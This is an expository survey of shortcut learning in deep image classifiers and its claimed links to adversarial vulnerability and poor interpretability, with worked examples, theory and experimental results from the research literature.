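# Shortcut learning in deep networks and its link to adversarial vulnerability and poor interpretability

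## Shortcuts, adversarial examples, opaque networks and the claim that joins them

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a neural network to solve a task using a cue that correlates with the right answer in its training data but is not part of what the answer means. In the standard example, a network recognises cows by the grass around them, so it does well on ordinary photographs of cows but fails on a cow standing on a beach. Deep networks have two other well-known weaknesses. An attacker can flip a network's answer with a change to the image too small for a person to notice, and researchers often cannot tell what a network's internal features represent. Some researchers hold that shortcut learning causes both. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what one means by a shortcut and by a hard-to-interpret network.

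### What a classifier learns from, and how developers test it

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as an image, and returns one of a fixed set of labels. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers collect labelled examples and choose a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answers depart from the labels. An optimiser then adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce the loss. In the basic procedure, only the labels specify the task. If two properties of the images predict the label equally well, the classifier can reach the same low loss using either one.

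Developers usually check the result by splitting one collection of data at random, training on one part and testing on the other. Both parts then come from the same distribution, and the test set is called i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed). A high score shows that the learned rule works on new examples of the same kind, but it doesn't show which rule the network learned.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a toy task. Each image shows a star or a moon. In the training set, stars appear only in the top right or bottom left, and moons only in the top left or bottom right. A small three-layer fully connected network easily classified new images with the same layout. But its accuracy fell to chance on images where position no longer went with category, because it had learned to use the object's position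 instead of its shape.

They used this example to build a taxonomy of decision rules with four nested levels: all possible rules, the rules that fit the training data, the rules that also pass an i.i.d. test, and the rules that also work on out-of-distribution data, meaning test data that differ systematically from the training data. Shortcuts are the rules that reach the third level but not the fourth.

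| Kind of rule | Training data | i.i.d. test | Out-of-distribution test | In the star-and-moon task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-solution | fails | fails | fails | answer "star" wherever there is a white pixel |
| Overfitting solution | works | fails | fails | memorise the individual training images |
| Shortcut | works | works | fails | go by location, or by the number of white pixels |
| Intended solution | works | works | works | go by shape |

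Counting white pixels works because the moons are smaller than the stars. A test set with randomised sizes exposes this rule, and one with randomised positions exposes the location rule. An out-of-distribution test reveals a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on it. The available shortcuts also depend on the architecture. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have taken the location shortcut because it applies the same filters everywhere in the image.

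They also concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". Nothing in the training images favours shape over location, and someone who wanted to sort pictures by position would call the location rule correct. The distinction is even less clear in real images. Standard networks label a cat with the skin texture of an elephant as an elephant. Texture is a genuine property of an animal, so it is arguably a core feature, one that belongs to what the label means. The networks' mistake is to treat it as the whole definition. A classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans is a clearer example of a shortcut. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token in the picture, and combined that with the hospital's rate of pneumonia. Its performance dropped on scans from new hospitals.

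### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed within a small set budget so that the network's answer changes although the true label does not. For a network $f$, an input $x$ that it classifies correctly as $y$, and a perturbation $\delta$, the conditions are

$$f(x+\delta) \neq y, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon .$$

The number $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, and the norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value. Attackers can use other norms, such as the Euclidean length of $\delta$, and a network that withstands attacks under one norm may fail under another. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Cameron Buckner, 2020) retells the best-known case, in which a network labelled an imperceptibly altered picture of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

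The standard way to find such inputs is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as a repeated step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction to move each pixel to raise the loss $L$ of the network with parameters $\theta$. The attack moves every pixel a distance $\alpha$ in that direction, and the projection $\Pi$ brings the result back into the set $x+S$ of allowed inputs. When Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around the same image, the runs ended at very similar loss values. They conjectured from this that other attacks using only gradients would do little better.

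Adversarial training turns the attack into a method of defence. The developer attacks each training input, keeps its correct label, and trains on the result:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization is ordinary training. In 2017 this method produced networks that, under the strongest attacks the team tried, kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The networks had to be considerably larger than those needed for the same task without attacks.

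### Three meanings of "hard to interpret"

Researchers call a network uninterpretable, or a black box, for at least three reasons, and evidence about one is often weak evidence about the others.

A network's features may match no human concept. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that standard image datasets contain patterns that predict the label well but that a small perturbation can reverse. It calls these non-robust features and describes them as "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans". It is doubtful that brittleness implies incomprehensibility. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) separates non-robust features that are artefacts of a dataset from those entangled with robust, meaningful patterns, and argues that the entangled ones are easier to interpret than adversarial perturbations make them look.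 Buckner reports an experiment that also casts doubt on the inference, in which people who saw nonsense images that fool networks could guess the networks' labels well above chance for most of the images.

A network may also be hard to interpret because its single neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. If one neuron fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars, a person would understand both concepts but still not know which one had activated it in a given picture. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. Superposition could in principle affect even a network that had learned only the intended features.

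Lastly, explanations of single decisions may look like noise. A saliency map shows how much each part of the input affects the output, and the simplest kind plots the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel. Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, describe such gradients as often noisy, unstable and very sensitive to small changes in the input. When people can't read a saliency map, the fault may lie with the network or with the explanation method.

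### The joint claim

Maciej Satkiewicz makes the boldest version of this claim. The abstract of his *Towards White Box Deep Learning* (2024) states that deep networks learn fragile "shortcut" features, which make them "difficult to interpret (black box) and vulnerable to adversarial attacks".

Geirhos and colleagues are more careful, writing that adversarial examples "can at least partly be interpreted as a consequence of shortcut learning" because the tiny changes alter predictive patterns that the network uses. On opacity, they mainly argue that the lack of pressure towards readable features helps to produce shortcuts. They note that standard networks do not require intermediate representations to be interpretable by humans, and so may extract overly simple features that work only for the particular dataset. They make the converse claim, that progress against shortcuts would make machine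 decisions more transparent, only in their conclusion.

For testing, the joint claim comes apart into three links:

1. Training prefers shortcuts. Given a shortcut and a core feature that both predict the label, networks rely on the shortcut more than its predictive value warrants.
2. Shortcuts cause adversarial weakness. Networks that rely on them more should be easier to fool, and taking the shortcut away should make a network harder to fool.
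3. Shortcuts cause opacity. Networks without them should be easier to read, in at least one of the three senses.

The joint claim requires all three to hold for the same features. The star-and-moon network shows why this condition is demanding. It is a textbook case of shortcut learning, yet its rule is easy to understand once explained. Defeating the rule itself means moving the star to another part of the picture, which changes many pixels too much to fit within any small perturbation budget. A tiny perturbation might still fool the network by exploiting a weakness in how it computes location, but knowing that the network uses location does not tell us whether such a weakness exists. The example therefore illustrates a preference for shortcuts but neither supports nor refutes the other two links.

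Some of the claim's own sources also weaken it. Ilyas and colleagues say in a footnote that their findings do not rule out other causes of adversarial vulnerability. Satkiewicz, working with a small network of his own design, reports that a model can be inherently interpretable and still not robust, so fixing opacity does not guarantee robustness. His later work with Corizzo and Pietroń poses a bigger problem for the link to opacity. The team took three standard networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and changed only the backward calculation that produces the explanation, leaving the networks' decisions unchanged. The new explanations did better than gradient-based ones in 46 of 60 comparisons of faithfulness, stability and localisation, and worse in seven. Satkiewicz and colleagues conclude that standard networks already contain a meaningful alignment between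 weights and inputs. They acknowledge that there is no generally agreed measure of explanation quality, but if the result holds, at least part of the noise in saliency maps comes from the explanation method rather than from shortcut features.

### When the claim becomes true by definition

The claim that shortcuts cause adversarial weakness risks being circular. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that passes i.i.d. tests and fails out-of-distribution tests. In the same article, they list adversarial attacks among useful out-of-distribution benchmarks, as tests on "model-specific worst-case" data. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) also takes out-of-distribution robustness to cover any change that preserves the meaning of the input, "random or adversarial". If adversarial attacks count as out-of-distribution tests, then any network that scores well on ordinary test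 images and fails on attacked ones has used a shortcut by definition, whatever is going on inside it. The claim then only restates that the network fails on attacked images, without explaining why.

Some other definitions have the same problem. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) find no unified definition in the field and describe three in use: a shortcut is a feature that gives high accuracy on i.i.d. data but fails when the distribution shifts, a feature whose correlation with the label is not causal, or a feature that is adversarially brittle. The third makes the link between shortcuts and adversarial vulnerability true by definition. Their own definition is comparative. They prove that whenever a core feature exists and a network is right some of the time but not always, some feature counts as a shortcut relative to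 that core feature. Saying that an imperfect network "has a shortcut" in this sense therefore adds no new information about it.

Even definitions that mention no attack disagree about cases. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. Given the core part, the spurious part must still carry information about the target $y$ during training and must carry none during deployment:

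$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp_{\text{train}} y \mid z_{\text{core}}, \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp_{\text{deploy}} y \mid z_{\text{core}} .$$

This fits the pneumonia classifier if the lungs in a scan leave some doubt about the label and knowing the hospital reduces that doubt. A strict reading excludes the star-and-moon task, because shape already determines the label and location adds no information.

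Non-robust features are a harder case because they do predict the labels of new natural images. Buckner asks whether they are real properties of the world that people don't perceive, or artefacts like lens flare in a photograph, which can help with prediction without belonging to the thing pictured. If they are real, it is less obvious that a network that uses them has missed the point of its task, even though an attacker can exploit them.

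Researchers can measure shortcut reliance without attacking the network, for example by planting a shortcut in the training data. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) introduced shiftMNIST, in which the position of one added pixel reveals the class of each training digit. The pixel is absent at test time, so the accuracy a network loses measures how much it relied on the pixel. Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, also measures shortcut learning as accuracy lost on clean test data, by comparing training on skewed data with training on clean data.

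A finer measure comes from Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. They generate data from two hidden features and set separately the predictivity of each (how reliably it indicates the label in the training data) and its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input). After training they put 900 evenly spaced combinations of the two features to the network and record whether its answers follow the shortcut or the core feature. They then subtract the reliance of an optimal classifier:

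$$\text{bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{model}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}} .$$

The subtraction matters because, when the two features are correlated, even a statistically ideal classifier may put some weight on the shortcut, and this sensible use of the evidence would otherwise look like a defect. Li and colleagues also define a graded measure, from 0 to 1, which is informative even in cases where knowing only that a shortcut exists is not. With red and green digits, for example, it compares the network's errors on pairs that differ only in colour with its errors on pairs that differ only in digit.

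Planted shortcuts are also useful because researchers don't have to find them first. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) points out that shortcuts in natural data are difficult to find, because networks may use non-robust features that people cannot notice and because saliency maps can fail basic sanity checks. A researcher who looks for shortcuts by reading a network's explanations will mostly find the ones that are easy to interpret, which skews any test of whether shortcuts make networks hard to interpret. However, planted shortcuts are less realistic, since a single added pixel may behave quite differently from the textures and backgrounds of ordinary photographs.

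## How training comes to prefer a shortcut

When the core feature does not fully determine the label, even an ideal classifier may use a shortcut. Networks often rely on a shortcut even when the core feature does determine the label, which is puzzling because they could reach zero loss without it. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, and Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, use linear models, which are simple enough to work through by hand, to study why this happens.

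### A worked example

Take a logistic regression with two inputs. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the core feature $x_c$ always equals the label. The shortcut $x_s$ is $+5$ or $-5$, and its sign agrees with the label in 95% of the training examples. The output is $w_c x_c + w_s x_s$, and the loss on one example is

$$\log\left(1+e^{-y(w_c x_c + w_s x_s)}\right).$$

Training starts with both weights at zero. The first gradient step, with learning rate $\eta$, changes each weight by $\eta/2$ times the average product of that input and the label:

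$$\Delta w_c = \tfrac{\eta}{2}\cdot 1 = 0.5\,\eta, \qquad \Delta w_s = \tfrac{\eta}{2}\cdot 5\,(0.95-0.05) = 2.25\,\eta .$$

The model multiplies these weights by the inputs again to produce an output, so the size of the shortcut counts twice. The core feature now contributes $0.5\eta$ and the shortcut $2.25\eta \times 5 = 11.25\eta$, which is 22.5 times as much. The model therefore gives the wrong answer on the 5% of examples where the two disagree. Using the core feature alone would classify every example correctly, but the first step gives more weight to the feature with the larger average product with the label, and a large feature can have the larger product even if it is sometimes wrong.

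Later steps partly undo this. The model soon fits the examples in which both features agree, so they affect the weights less, while the conflicting examples push the shortcut's weight down. The shortcut's contribution to the output settles near $\tfrac12\ln(0.95/0.05)\approx 1.47$, where the effects of the two groups balance. The core feature's contribution keeps growing, roughly as the logarithm of training time, and once it exceeds the shortcut's, the model classifies the conflicting examples correctly.

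As training continues indefinitely, the direction of the weights approaches that of the max-margin solution, which is the smallest set of weights that gives every example a margin of at least 1. An example's margin is its label times the model's output. Here that requires $w_c + 5w_s \ge 1$ and $w_c - 5w_s \ge 1$, and the smallest weights that satisfy both are $w_c = 1$ and $w_s = 0$. The shortcut's relative contribution therefore shrinks to zero in the limit, but very slowly. With a learning rate of 0.1, it falls to a fifth of the core feature's contribution after about 36,000 steps and to a tenth only after more than 50 million. A model stopped at 36,000 steps would still make mistakes if the shortcut were more than five times larger at test time than in training.

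Nagarajan and colleagues prove a general version of this result. For a shortcut of size $B$ that agrees with the label with probability $p$, in data whose max-margin solution ignores the shortcut, the ratio of the two contributions shrinks no faster than $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is training time, and it is at most of the order

$$\frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}{\ln t}.$$

A network takes longer to unlearn a stronger correlation. This cause of shortcut reliance is called a statistical skew because it comes only from the proportions of the examples.

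To check whether the effect also occurs in neural networks, they built a control dataset in which every image appeared twice, once with a shortcut that agreed with the label and once with one that disagreed. They then made a skewed version by duplicating the agreeing copies to reach a ratio of ten to one. Duplication changes the proportions but not the max-margin solution. A fully connected network trained on handwritten digits and a ResNet (a convolutional network) trained on CIFAR-10 both relied more on the shortcut after training on the skewed set. Since the two sets contained the same distinct images, the extra reliance must have come from how often each kind of example appeared.

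### Why endless training may not remove the shortcut

The worked example is unusually favourable to the core feature, because one core weight fits all the examples equally well. Real images are less uniform, and when Nagarajan and colleagues fitted max-margin classifiers to random features of handwritten digits, they found that the weights had to grow as the training set grew. They don't explain the growth but suspect that larger samples contain more rare and difficult examples.

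This growth makes the shortcut cheap. One way to fit the data is to use the core features for everything, which takes a large weight vector $\mathbf{w}_{\text{all}}$. Alternatively, the classifier can use the shortcut for the majority of examples, where it agrees with the label, and fit only the conflicting minority with core features. The minority is small, so it needs only a smaller vector $\mathbf{w}_{\min}$. The max-margin solution has the smallest weights overall and so mixes in the shortcut. The gap between the two vectors is what Nagarajan and colleagues call a geometric skew. With a shortcut of size 1 and $\kappa = \|\mathbf{w}_{\min}\|/\|\mathbf{w}_{\text{all}}\|$, they show that

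$$1-2\sqrt{\kappa}\;\le\; w_s \;\le\; \frac{1}{\kappa}-1 .$$

When the minority is tiny, $\kappa$ is close to 0 and $w_s$ is at least about 1. Reversing the shortcut then subtracts about 2 from a margin of about 1, which flips the prediction. When the shortcut carries no information, $\kappa$ approaches 1 and the upper bound forces $w_s$ towards 0.

Puli and colleagues reach a similar result by adding noise. Their data have a core feature that perfectly predicts the label, a shortcut ten times as large that agrees with the label 90% of the time, and 298 dimensions of noise. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples and tested it on data in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. The model fitted the training set perfectly, but its test accuracy stayed below 40% even after 50,000 passes through the training data. It was about 90% accurate on test examples where the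 shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% accurate on the rest.

Each conflicting training example has its own random noise vector, so the model can memorise all of these examples by adding a little of each vector to its weights, without using the core feature. In high dimensions the noise vectors barely overlap, so memorising one example hardly affects the others. Combining the shortcut with memorised noise takes smaller weights than any linear solution that depends mostly on the core feature, provided that the shortcut is large enough and there are enough dimensions and few enough conflicting examples. The model had fewer weights (300) than training examples, so this pattern didn't depend on excess capacity.

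Puli and colleagues attribute shortcut learning to the preference for large margins. In this setting, a linear classifier that gives every training example the same margin must use the core feature alone, because using the shortcut would raise some margins and lower others. They report that loss functions that encourage equal margins reduce shortcut learning on several vision and language tasks. This supports their explanation, although the losses could help for other reasons.

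Whether longer training removes a shortcut therefore depends on the data. It eventually does in the four-point example, but not when the model can easily handle the exceptions. Large networks can do this by memorising them, so the second case is probably closer to ordinary practice.

### How one learned feature holds back another

Under the logistic loss, an example with margin $m$ contributes to the gradient in proportion to $1/(1+e^{m})$. This factor is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and about 0.047 at a margin of 3. Once a shortcut has given most examples a margin of 3, they contribute less than a tenth as much to the gradient as they did at a margin of 0, so they do much less to make the network learn anything else.

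Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named the effect gradient starvation. They studied frequency: a feature present in many examples of a class slows the learning of a rarer one. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, extended the idea to features that differ in strength. They treat a network as approximately linear in its parameters and split what it learns into independent directions, each with a strength $s_j$ and a final response $z_j^*$. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

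$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0 ,$$

that is, if making $i$ stronger leaves the trained network responding less to $j$. They prove that this happens for two coupled features of unequal strength in a two-class problem. The proof assumes a very wide network whose features hardly change during training, so it applies only loosely to practical networks, which learn new features as they go.

Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units on two interlocking crescents of points. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they shifted the points just enough for a straight line to separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser didn't restore the curved boundary.

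The image tests of gradient starvation are harder to interpret. One used Colored MNIST, where colour agrees with the label in 80% to 90% of training examples and the relationship reverses at test time. Ordinary training scored 23.7% on the test set, while spectral decoupling, which penalises large outputs instead of large weights, scored 68.4%. But a quarter of the labels in this dataset are deliberately wrong, so the digit's shape predicts the label only 75% of the time. Colour is the better predictor during training, and even a statistically ideal classifier would follow it, so the low score of ordinary training is not good evidence of gradient starvation.

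When only colour was available, the network trained with spectral decoupling scored 9.4%, the same as the ordinary network, so it had also learned the colour rule. But it was less confident about colour and had learned enough about shape to override that rule. On this account, the damage comes mainly from failing to learn the core feature rather than from learning the shortcut.

A test on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, avoids the problem with label noise because hair colour determines the label. The task was to tell blond from dark hair, and blond men made up only 0.85% of the training images. An ordinary network reached 94.6% accuracy overall but only 40.4% on blond men, its worst group. Spectral decoupling raised accuracy on that group to 83.2% but lowered overall accuracy by three points. The researchers used a modified penalty here, with four settings tuned separately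 for the two hair colours, so some of the gain may come from rebalancing the classes.

Starvation can also be useful. If the dominant feature still works on new data, failing to learn weaker ones protects the network from overfitting. Pezeshki and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why networks generalise well on i.i.d. tests.

### Simplicity bias

Besides size and frequency, simplicity may also give a shortcut an advantage. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, define a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible with that feature alone. In their data, a linear feature needs one piece because positive values mean one class and negative values the other. A "slab" feature alternates between the classes in separate bands, so one with five bands needs four pieces.

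They combined such features into 50-dimensional datasets in which every feature predicted the label perfectly. After training, they scrambled one group of features at a time by swapping values between examples, which removes the information a feature carries about the label but keeps its distribution. They then measured how well the network ranked one class above the other using AUC, where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Scrambling the simplest feature reduced the AUC to 0.5, while scrambling all the others left it at 1.0. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and a fully connected network still used only the simple feature when 249 complex ones were available. Without the simple feature, the same networks learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy, so they had the capacity to use them.

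Shah and colleagues also prove the result for a network with one hidden layer, on data with one linear feature and one three-band feature. The first gradient step of the worked example shows part of the reason. If the two outer bands of a slab feature contain equal numbers of examples, the feature's average product with the label is zero, so the step does not move a linear unit towards that feature. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that demonstrations of this kind depend on partly artificial datasets because the field has had no general definition of a feature. They rigorously define simplicity bias for one-hidden-layer networks and show that such networks have it.

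Shah and colleagues built images by stacking a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph. One class paired the digit zero with cars, and the other paired the digit one with trucks. Four standard architectures all used only the digit, and scrambling the photographs made no difference. The comparison isn't quite even for GoogLeNet, one of the four. It reached only 95.4% accuracy on the photographs alone, so for that network the digit was more reliable as well as simpler.

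In a further, cleaner experiment with slab data, Shah and colleagues made the linear feature noisy, so that it could give at most 95% accuracy, and kept the seven-band features perfect. Fully connected networks still relied on the linear feature alone and scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on the test set. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not change this. Relying on the linear feature lowered accuracy even on i.i.d. test data, so strictly speaking it is worse than a shortcut as defined earlier.

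The same bias made the networks vulnerable to small perturbations. A classifier that averaged all $d$ features would withstand perturbations whose Euclidean length grows as $\sqrt{d}$, because an attacker would have to change many features at once. The trained networks relied on one feature, so a perturbation of roughly constant size was enough to fool them. Shah and colleagues computed universal perturbations, single changes that fool a network on many inputs, and found that more than 99% of the perturbation budget went into the simplest feature in each of their three main datasets. On the slab data, different architectures produced nearly the same perturbation.

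These results show that simplicity bias can be extreme, but not how often this happens. Nobody can count the straight pieces a decision boundary would need to recognise a cow by its shape or by the grass around it. Shah and colleagues hypothesise that natural shortcuts are simple features.

### Predictivity and availability

Hermann and colleagues use "availability" to mean something broader than simplicity. They object that the "strength" of a feature in the theory of gradient starvation mixes availability with predictivity.

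The synthetic data has two hidden features, a shortcut and a core feature. Each feature's value is drawn from a bell curve whose centre depends on the class, and the distance between the centres sets how well the feature predicts the class. The value is then multiplied by a scaling factor and a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, and the input is the sum of the two resulting vectors. A larger scaling factor makes a feature more available. In some experiments, a feature also passed through layers of a random network, which hid it without destroying it. The core feature predicted the class correctly 90% of the time.

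When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, trained networks relied on the more available one. With a large enough advantage in availability, they preferred the shortcut even when it was less predictive. Deeper networks had a stronger bias, but the activation function, the operation each hidden unit applies to its input, mattered even more. Networks with linear units showed little bias, while a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

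This result differs from the worked example, in which a linear model relied heavily on a large shortcut, because the classes in Hermann and colleagues' datasets overlap. No weights classify every example correctly, so the loss reaches its minimum at finite weights. Making a feature ten times larger makes its best weight ten times smaller and leaves the resulting classifier unchanged. A linear model that trains long enough reaches this classifier whatever the sizes of the features. In the worked example, the classes don't overlap and no finite weights minimize the loss, so the shortcut's advantage from the first training steps lasts much longer.

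Nonlinear networks do not have this protection. Hermann and colleagues analyse a wide two-layer network as a kernel method, a technique that predicts from measured similarities between inputs. Write $a_1, a_2$ for the scaling factors of the two features and $\mu_1, \mu_2$ for the separations that set their predictivity. In a linear network the prediction is equally sensitive to both features whatever their scaling. In a network of ReLU units, which pass positive values and set negative ones to zero, the difference in sensitivity has the sign of

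$$a_1^2\mu_1^2 - a_2^2\mu_2^2 .$$

The network favours the feature with the larger product of scale and separation, so a big advantage in one can make up for a deficit in the other. The difference appears only in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure, and the derivation uses a quadratic approximation to the kernel and assumes narrow class distributions. The derivation gives the direction of the bias but does not estimate its size well.

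In images, a feature's availability depends partly on its area. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet on images of a circle and a square whose colours each predicted the label, and the network relied more on the larger shape. When the circle had four times the availability of the square, the network preferred the circle even though its colour was less predictive. Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than the object does, which may be why they so often become shortcuts. On Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water scenes, networks used the background more than an ideal classifier would. Making the bird larger, blanking out patches of background or removing the background's colour improved accuracy on birds in the wrong habitat. These interventions are the best support for availability as a cause of shortcut learning in realistic images, because changing the background's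 extent or colour changed the networks' behaviour.

### Texture or local shape

The best-known claim about natural images is that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet classify by texture, while people classify by shape. It comes from an experiment that Geirhos and co-authors published in 2019. They used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, to make cue-conflict images such as a cat with elephant skin. The networks mostly named the object that supplied the texture, and people mostly named the one that supplied the shape.

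Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute that reading. They argue that the repainted textures brought colours and fragments of outline with them, so a "texture" answer may have rested on something else. The texture also covered both the object and the background, which gave it more area than the shape. Human participants answered by clicking silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. The objection about area fits the finding by Hermann and colleagues that a feature is more available when it takes up more of the image. Hermann and colleagues also cite a 2022 experiment by Tartaglini and colleagues in which networks relied more on shape as the background texture faded.

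Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time, instead of setting cues against each other, and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 800 ImageNet pictures in 16 categories and showed them to 20 people for 200 milliseconds each. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter that preserves edges. To disrupt global shape, they cut each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6-by-6 grid disrupted local shape as well.

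| | Texture suppressed | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet50, modern training | – | – | 62% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | – | – | 65% |
| People | – | – | 76% |

The figures are the share of original accuracy that remained. A network that recognised objects only by texture should do well on shuffled pieces, because each piece keeps its texture, so the fall to 28% is strong evidence against a pure texture account. The 80% under texture suppression is weaker evidence, because the suppression was milder than the shuffling. In Burgert and colleagues' own measurements, with nearly identical settings, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture in place, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces, which might lower a network's accuracy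 for reasons unrelated to missing shape.

The dispute changes which cue networks are thought to rely on more than it changes the case for shortcut learning. A network that depends on small parts of an outline still uses less of the object than people do, and it will fail when those parts are disturbed. But local shape is more plausibly a core feature than texture is, because an ear or a wheel is part of what makes something a cat or a car. Losing local shape also hurt people's performance the most. The cue networks rely on also depends on the subject matter. Burgert and colleagues found that networks for medical images relied more on colour and those for satellite and aerial images more on texture, so "texture bias" does not describe convolutional networks in general.

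### Architecture, training recipe and noise

The two ResNet50 rows in the table differ only in training. With the modern recipe, which includes stronger regularisation, more varied image distortions and longer training, the network kept 62% of its accuracy when local shape was removed, up from 28%. Changing to ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional design, added only three percentage points. Other architectures with modern training, including EfficientNet and MobileNet, still depended heavily on local shape, so a better recipe doesn't help every network equally. Of the models Burgert and colleagues tested, those trained on both images and text came closest to the human pattern.

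Randomness during training also affects shortcut bias. Li and colleagues found that a network trained on a two-class version of Colored MNIST learned colour quickly and the digit later, much as the core feature overtakes the shortcut in the worked example. When they added random noise to the images, shortcut bias increased, although the noise carried no information about the label. The analysis by Puli and colleagues suggests that the network can use the noise to memorise the exceptions to the colour shortcut, so it relies less on the digit.

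Smaller batches had the opposite effect. A batch is the group of examples used to compute one training step, and the steps fluctuate more when batches are small. Li and colleagues model training as an evolutionary game in which each example is a player that reinforces either the part of the network that detects the shortcut or the part that detects the core feature. In this model, steps computed on the full dataset favour the shortcut, while the fluctuations of small batches allow the core feature to dominate. The proof relies on the strong assumption that the two parts form early and don't interact.

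It also seems to conflict with the slab experiments, in which Shah and colleagues varied the batch size and still found networks that ignored every complex feature. The datasets may explain the difference. A network can learn from a digit's shape early in training, and random fluctuations can then push it towards relying on that shape. A seven-band slab feature provides almost no gradient at the start, so the fluctuations may have little to amplify.

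## How reliance on weak cues makes a network easy to fool

The star-and-moon task showed that a preference for shortcuts does not by itself explain adversarial examples. To fool a network with a tiny change, an attacker needs a cue that predicts the label on ordinary inputs but that the change can reverse. Theorists have defined such cues exactly and proved that, for some simple kinds of data, ordinary training produces networks that depend on them.

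### Useful and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $g$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With labels $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$, a feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[y\, g(x)\right] \ge \rho .$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma > 0$, if it still correlates with the label after the worst allowed perturbation of each input:

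$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\inf_{\delta \in S}\, y\, g(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma .$$

A useful non-robust feature satisfies the first condition but makes the left side of the second negative. It helps the classifier on clean data, but an attacker can perturb the input so that the feature favors the wrong class.

In this framework, a classifier computes a weighted sum of features and uses its sign as the prediction. The ordinary loss depends only on how useful each feature is, so training does not favor a robust feature over an equally useful non-robust one. The adversarial loss depends on how much of a feature's correlation with the label remains after an attack.

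Ilyas and colleagues concede that the definition of a "useful non-robust feature" is broader than the idea behind it. Adding a fragile but useless function to a robust, useful feature can produce a feature that meets the definition but contains no fragile information about the label. They argue that their experiments rule this out for the features they found.

### Ten thousand weak cues

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues describe a task with one strong feature and many weak ones. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The strong feature is also $+1$ or $-1$, and it equals the label 95% of the time. In an example with 10,000 weak features, each independently follows a bell curve with mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 1.

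The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time, barely better than chance. Averaging all 10,000 features leaves the mean at $0.03y$ but shrinks the standard deviation to $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$. The mean is then three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so the sign of the average is right 99.87% of the time.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 can shift the mean of each weak feature from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, which reduces the accuracy of the average to 0.13%. Each change is small compared with the feature's natural spread of 1, but the 10,000 changes all push the average in the same direction, while the natural variation mostly cancels out. A change of 0.06 can move the strong feature only from 1 to 0.94, which leaves its sign unchanged.

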